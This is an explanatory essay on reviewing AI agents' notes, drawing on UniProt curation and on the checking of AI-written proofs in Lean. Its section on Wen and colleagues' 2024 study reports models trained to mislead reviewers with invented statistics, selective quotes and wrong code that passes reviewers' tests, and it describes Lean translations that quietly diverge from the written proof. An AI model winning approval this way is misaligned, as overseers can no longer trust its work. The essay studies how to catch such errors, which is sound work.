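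Both Swiss-Prot and GenBank NR listed the wrong function for one soybean protein, although a published experiment had already identified the protein correctly. A curator can miss such a paper, and the mistake then has the authority of a reviewed entry.

The data are also more than 20 years old, but the problem persists. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, a 2021 laboratory study, tested 122 proteins from one class of enzymes and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in that class may be mislabeled. That class was poorly studied, and one class can't represent all enzymes.

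### Whether curators can keep up

In *Manual curation is not sufficient for annotation of genomic databases* (2007), William Baumgartner and colleagues examined gaps in two large biological databases, using a chart that software teams use to see whether they are fixing bugs as fast as they find them. They concluded that curators would take far too long to finish annotating even the most important model organisms, such as the mouse, and would never finish all the species sequenced by then.

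Ten years later, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017), in *On expert curation and scalability*, argued that curation at Swiss-Prot could keep up, counting papers rather than proteins. Swiss-Prot's curators fully processed only 8,000 to 10,000 of the more than one million biomedical papers published each year, but they looked at 50,000 to 70,000 and rejected most of those for good reasons.

For six months, five curators recorded what they did with each paper they came across in their normal work. Of 4,680 papers, 814 (17%) were new and worth adding. About a third were outside the database's scope, 385 repeated what was already there, and 313 didn't have strong enough evidence. For a single protein, spastin, 77 papers added nothing new. More than 22,000 papers mention the protein Ki-67, but most only as a marker of dividing cells.

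The team also drew 500 papers at random from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Only ten, or 2%, deserved full curation. From this the team estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 papers a year are relevant and that it covers 35–45% of them.

The estimate rests on only ten papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, or about 10,000 to 40,000 relevant papers a year. Swiss-Prot might cover nearly all of them or less than a quarter. The five curators' records give some support to the team's figure, because 584 of the 1,398 relevant papers they found (42%) were already in Swiss-Prot.

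Poux and colleagues work on the database they are defending, and they decide which papers count as relevant. They also say they lack the resources to cover organisms that few scientists study. So they show that the team can follow most of the important work on humans and other well-studied species if it is strict about what it reads. This is compatible with Baumgartner's conclusion, because most proteins will never be the subject of a paper.

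Swiss-Prot's curators were more consistent than the reviewers in the GovMem experiment, who gave the same verdict on only 59% of agents' notes. Two curators independently sorted the 500 random papers and agreed on more than 99% of them. Most were easy to sort because 452 had nothing to do with the database. But even if every disagreement fell among the other 48, the curators still agreed on at least 44 of those, or 92%. They had clear categories and years of shared practice, and unlike GovMem's reviewers, they didn't have to guess at future tasks.

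### Rules made from reviewed entries

UniProt extends its curators' work by using reviewed entries to annotate unreviewed ones. Software groups closely related proteins in Swiss-Prot, finds the annotations they all share, and gives these to unreviewed proteins of the same kind. One of UniProt's systems, UniRule, applies rules that assign proteins with certain features to a family and give them that family's name and function. Another system learns such rules automatically. One recent addition of 9,141 rules to this system produced about 120 million predictions for over 20 million proteins.

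Bateman and colleagues report that about 232,000 reviewed entries and about 28 million unreviewed ones are linked to a chemical reaction in a standard catalogue. That is roughly 120 unreviewed entries for each reviewed one.

This is safer than copying the label of the nearest match, because the annotation comes from several reviewed entries that agree, not from a label that may itself have been copied. A mistake in a rule can still affect thousands of proteins, but if each entry records which rule produced its annotation, fixing the rule can fix them all. Simple copying leaves no such record. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the mislabelled sequences in GenBank NR, only three had been corrected.

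A team that reviews agents' notes could do something similar. Suppose a reviewer has approved 15 notes about how individual services handle dates, and all 15 services follow the same standard. The reviewer could approve a single rule covering all services built on the same framework, and software could then apply it to new ones. The team would need to check that the services follow the standard because of the framework, and to keep an exception for any service that works differently.

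About 17% of curated proteins are annotated with metal-binding sites, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones, so UniProt challenged researchers to predict the missing sites. It gave them a training set of known examples, but every entry produced many false positives.

### Language models at UniProt

UniProt already names proteins with ProtNLM, a language model it developed with Google Research. ProtNLM generates a description of a protein from its amino acid sequence. By 2024, it had named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". No curator could have read that many names, and they are in the unreviewed part of the database.

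Bateman and colleagues call the model accurate, but their overview gives no error rate. The model names proteins for which other methods had found nothing, so its mistakes are probably hard to detect. Biologists who see a protein labeled "uncharacterized" know to look for more evidence, but they may not look if it has a plausible wrong name.

UniProt is more cautious with models that read scientific papers. Its curators already use machine learning to find relevant papers. In 2024 they were also testing in pilot projects how well language models could write a first summary of a publication, to enrich unreviewed entries and to help curators get through more papers. The team was also considering having a model draft annotations from a paper and asking the paper's authors to check them.

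Asking the authors could solve the problem outside reviewers have with agents' notes, because authors know what their experiment showed. But they may overrate their own results, so a curator would still have to decide how much weight the paper deserves. UniProt already has a curator review each submission from scientists, and it had received 3,967 by 2024. The entry shows who contributed the information and links to a profile that readers can use to judge that person's expertise.

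*Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a 2026 review of AI in curation, describes curators as a small, underfunded profession facing an exponentially growing literature. It covers language models and agents that recommend papers and extract data, with people still involved. The October 2026 paper on glycosylation still describes Swiss-Prot as entries whose information an expert curator has added and evaluated. So language models may change how curators spend their time before they change who decides which entries are promoted to Swiss-Prot.

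### Showing unreviewed entries with a label

UniProt publishes predictions before anyone has checked them. Users can search reviewed and unreviewed entries together, and each entry shows which kind it is. A biologist studying an obscure bacterium gets a prediction to work with, and one who needs reliable examples can filter for reviewed entries. Curators can also take their time, because an entry that waits years for review is still of some use.

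This only works if the label stays with the information. Schnoes and colleagues cite "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", the name of a structural feature that many different enzymes share. Databases had copied the name into entries for individual proteins without its source. A reader would take it to mean an enzyme that carries out both reactions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily.

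Since 2025 there has been a third level. UniProt keeps the sequences it removes in an archive called UniParc, which holds about a billion entries. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder found that about 126 million proteins had moved there after last appearing in the main database in 2025, with another 59 million due to follow. Most of the removed entries came from genomes that UniProt considers redundant, poorly classified or of low quality, so removal isn't evidence of whether an annotation was right.

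They warn that archived proteins are harder to find and come with less information. The losses are also uneven. Only 22.6% of the proteins from archaea, single-celled organisms that often live in extreme places, stay in the main database. Many of these organisms have no close relative in that database, so the removed entries may not be duplicates. A company that archives old agent notes to reduce clutter could similarly lose the only note about a system that few people use.

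Labels protect less well when the reader is an agent. A biologist can treat an unreviewed entry with suspicion, but an agent that finds an unreviewed note in its context window may act on it anyway, as Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge about their "unselected" file. Software could make the label more effective, for instance by returning unreviewed notes only when no approved note covers the subject, or by requiring approval for any risky action based on an unreviewed note.

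### Where agent notes are different

A protein's function in a cell doesn't change over the life of the database, though biologists may change their minds about it. The curators could therefore wait several years for better evidence about DENND1B. But a note about which branch of a repository is protected can become false within a week, so spending a month reviewing it carefully would be a waste of time.

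Curators can also use published literature. Several laboratories may have studied the same protein and described their methods in peer-reviewed papers. Those papers can still be wrong, but a curator can compare them and judge which experiment was better. An agent's note is often supported only by the log of one session, so the reviewer may have to run a test to get more evidence, which takes longer than looking up a second paper.

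Rules that extend approved notes to similar cases are also harder to justify for repositories than for proteins. Similar proteins tend to have similar functions because they share ancestors, but two repositories with almost the same folder structure can have completely different rules for releasing software because two teams made different decisions. A rule that extends an approved note from one repository to another needs a specific reason, such as a shared framework or a company-wide policy.

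Swiss-Prot is a better model for notes about things that rarely change and have a source people can open, such as a published file format or the terms of a contract. An organisation could have a specialist review these notes once, with a reference for each claim, and let thousands of agents use them for years.

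## Approving answers and proofs that the reviewer cannot follow

A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading will miss bad notes, as the tests of Claude Code's permission prompts suggest. But a reviewer can also read a note carefully, open its source and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Shorter queues and more breaks won't fix this, because they don't give the reviewer more knowledge or make the note easier to check. This problem will probably get worse as agents improve, since companies will want them to write about things their own staff haven't worked out.

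### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can get better at convincing people without getting better at its task. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, it won't lower the predicted ratings either, so the first model can earn a high rating with a wrong answer that looks right.

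In the reading task, the model got a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

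The researchers trained the reading model once with ratings of answers to this kind of question and once with general ratings from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few ratings of programs, so they imitated how reviewers test programs instead. Students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

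| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | Reviewers' overall error rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose. In the first reading test, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

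If one candidate note in ten is bad and reviewers reject 5% of the good ones, the false promotion rate rises from about 3.4% to 5.3% when the catch rate falls from 70% to 52%, as it did in the programming task.

The reviewers still made an effort after the model was trained. Those in the reading task used the full three minutes before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

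But the participants had only a few minutes to read 3,800 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour. The correct answers in the reading task came from people with no time limit, so careful readers can evidently work them out. The experiment therefore shows only what capable people miss in a few minutes. Still, many reviewers of agents' notes have less than three minutes for each one.

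The models were small even for 2024 and far weaker than today's, so we can't infer much about current systems from the percentages. The underlying problem can still arise, even without training. If a company tries several prompts for its note-writing agent and keeps the one whose notes reviewers approve most often, it may have chosen the prompt that produces the best notes or the one whose mistakes are hardest to notice. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correct answers instead of approval, it misled people far less often when it was wrong. A company could likewise choose its prompt by how many of the approved notes later turn out to be true.

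### Explanations that hide the mistake

Every answer in the reading task came with an argument. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often revealed that the answer was wrong, for instance by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent. It also invented more convincing evidence and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one case, invented statistics about academic publishing led a reviewer to agree with the wrong answer.

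An agent's notes can quote a genuine sentence out of context. A reviewer who only checks that the quotation appears in the source will approve it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read what comes before and after the sentence in the source.

The programs changed in a similar way. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their tests, which its wrong programs were now better at passing. A more recent study by Dissanayake and colleagues found the same weakness.

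Reviewers shouldn't take a fluent explanation as evidence that an answer is right. After training, more people were completely certain that a wrong answer in the reading task was right. The experiment can't show whether an explanation is worse than none, because every answer the reviewers saw came with an argument.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. Similarly, a company that plants false notes to test its reviewers will overestimate their catch rate if the planted errors are cruder than the agents' real ones.

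Expertise helps, but experts can be confident and wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five attempts were probably correct, but showed that one proof OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

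### What Lean checks

Mathematicians can get a kind of help that most reviewers lack. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* includes a small example, adapted from an American school competition. Let x and p be real numbers, with x < 2 and |x − 2| = p. The theorem is that

x − p = 2 − 2p.

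The proof first shows that |x − 2| equals −(x − 2), because x − 2 is negative. The rest is simple algebra. Once Lean has accepted the proof, a reviewer doesn't need to read those steps to know whether the theorem is true, and wouldn't need to even if there were a million of them.

Reviewers do need to read the theorem. Suppose it assumes x < 2, and a model accidentally adds the condition x > 2. No number satisfies both, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, and the theorem would be worthless. The definitions matter too. If someone declares two numbers as natural numbers instead of real numbers, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, so a line that looks like ordinary subtraction means something else.

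Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which may include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

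About 42% of the main results, roughly 156 families, came with a Lean proof. The other 216 or so rest on a written argument alone.

For the formalised results, people mainly have to check that the Lean statement matches the claim. One manuscript is a 199-page argument that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Someone has also repeated the machine check separately. A number theorist who knows Lean could probably read the nine lines in a few minutes.

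Even this easier kind of review takes time to organise. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Someone has to follow the argument for each of the other 216 families. Suppose a specialist needs two weeks for each of these, and one hour to compare a formal statement with the original problem (both figures are invented). One specialist would then need more than eight years for the unformalised families and about a month for the formalised ones. Some results are easier to check. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, and a mathematician can often test a counterexample directly.

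OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

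The withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up about 2.4% of the collection. Most of the others had received hardly any scrutiny by then, so this figure isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs without Lean verification.

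The sign error also shows why reviewers need to know which results depend on each other. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The collection's proof about this problem relies on two other new results from the same release, so it fails if either of them does. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first.

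Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. He expects acceptance by mathematicians to take time.

Some experts couldn't follow the papers at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Editors can expect authors to write clearly, so rejecting the paper would be reasonable, but it wouldn't show that the proof is wrong. Similarly, a company that receives an unintelligible note from an agent should send it back or defer it rather than record the claim as false.

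The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online guide to 103 of the families, puts a badge on those with a Lean formalisation. The badge works like UniProt's labels for reviewed and unreviewed entries, and readers can misunderstand it in a similar way, because a family with a correct Lean proof can still have mistakes in its written paper.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with a theorem that a student could check. For x ≥ −1, the expression

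x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative. They gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0, this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and its Lean proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong.

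A model translating a written argument into Lean keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process checks whether the code still follows the argument. If the argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code that OpenAI published on 8 September as its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. At one step, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The comparison appeared online on 6 October.

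They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work, because the Lean code doesn't support that bound.

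Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This means no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text, though programs could still do well on ordinary papers.

A model, Astra, did help them find the mismatches. They told it they were worried about a particular lemma, and in under four minutes it identified the two bounds and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code. They could then compare the two themselves, though they describe the manual checking as very time-consuming. Because they had told Astra what they suspected, the example can't show how often it would raise false alarms.

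When the mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in the October collection, it gave a less useful critique, replying that the result was "a serious hallucination". Unless a verdict like this identifies a specific faulty step, the reader just has a second claim to check. A machine reviewer of agents' notes would be much more helpful if it wrote "the log shows the test was skipped, line 212" than if it wrote "this note seems unreliable". These two cases can't show whether critiques help people catch a larger share of errors. When Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024, researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

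### Approving a proof of 1,147 pages

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result on another famous problem, this one about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

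This seems like a sound way to approve something the reviewer can't follow. The physicists relied on Lean for the logic, used their own expertise to check what the code was about, and were open about the part they hadn't mastered. The result covers only the first half of the problem, whether the theory stands on firm mathematical ground, and not the second half, about the masses of particles, so a note saying "Yang–Mills problem solved" would have been wrong even though the proof passed review.

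But outsiders couldn't judge the written proof, because OpenAI hadn't released it when Mint reported the committee's decision. The committee's task was also much harder than reading the nine lines about the zeta function. The Lean code has around a million lines, and the physicists presumably had to check many definitions that weren't already in a standard library. A formal proof therefore saves the reviewer more work when more of its statement uses definitions that people already trust.

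Extra machine checks can't replace a person checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a conjecture about which mathematical expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently built checkers, but that no full review by human mathematicians was publicly documented. Using three checkers protects against a bug in one of them, but all three would still accept the proof if the formal statement were wrong.

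### Turning a note into a test

A shared store can require a formal proof before promoting an entry. One project listed on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, has agents contribute to a common library of proofs, and Lean checks every contribution. According to the project's description, even an adversarial agent "cannot poison the library". This holds for false proofs, but an agent could still add a correct theorem with a misleading name, and a later agent might rely on the name.

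Some agents' notes make claims that a program can test, though few are theorems. Suppose an agent writes, "The import tool rejects files with more than 10,000 rows." A test can check that the tool accepts a file with 10,000 rows and rejects one with 10,001. The reviewer can read those two cases without understanding the tool's code. The test is a stronger check than having a later agent reread the cited lines, as GitHub's does, because it shows how the tool behaves. The team can also run the test every night and withdraw the note when the limit changes.

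A test is weaker than a proof because it covers only the cases it runs. The import tool might have a different limit for compressed files, and the two test files wouldn't reveal this. The agent might also write a test that is narrower than its note, as OpenAI's Lean code proved a weaker bound than the one stated in the paper. If the agent tested only spreadsheets but wrote "files" in the note, the reviewer should narrow the note to spreadsheets or ask for more tests.

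The reviewer also shouldn't leave the choice of test cases entirely to the agent. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs passed even the tests that people wrote themselves. A colleague who knows how customers use the import tool may think of a case that neither the agent nor the reviewer considered.

### Notes that rest on judgment

Other notes give advice that no test can prove right or wrong. Suppose an AI customer service agent has offered a discount to 40 people who wanted to cancel a subscription, and 26 stayed. The agent writes a note that says, "Customers who ask to cancel usually want a lower price. Offer a discount before processing the cancellation." It adds a well-written explanation and links to all 40 conversations.

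The reviewer can confirm the 26 and still have little idea whether the advice is good. Some of those customers might have stayed anyway, or may cancel next month. Others may have wanted to leave because the product kept failing, and the discount only delayed that. The company may also not want to make cancelling harder, even if doing so makes money.

Before approving such a note, the reviewer should be able to state in their own words what agents will do differently because of it, and to separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. Here, the agent observed that 26 customers stayed after getting an offer and inferred that price was the reason. The reviewer should then name the most plausible other explanation and say why they don't accept it. If they can't rule out that these customers would have stayed without a discount, they could ask for a comparison with customers who got no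 offer.

The reviewer also needs to know when the advice doesn't apply. It might suit people who complain about the price but not someone closing an account for a relative who has died. Finally, they should be able to name a result that would make them withdraw the note, such as most of the 26 cancelling within three months.

A reviewer who can't follow an answer or proof could approve a smaller claim, for example that 26 of 40 customers stayed after the agent offered a discount. The five physicists did something similar when they vouched that the code matched the problem but didn't vouch for every page of the proof. Agents could use the smaller claim as information without treating it as an instruction.

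Writing these answers down would take several minutes per note, so a company could require them only for notes that can't be tested and that affect many people. Written answers give a colleague something more specific to disagree with than a click on "approve", but they won't prevent a confident reviewer from being wrong.
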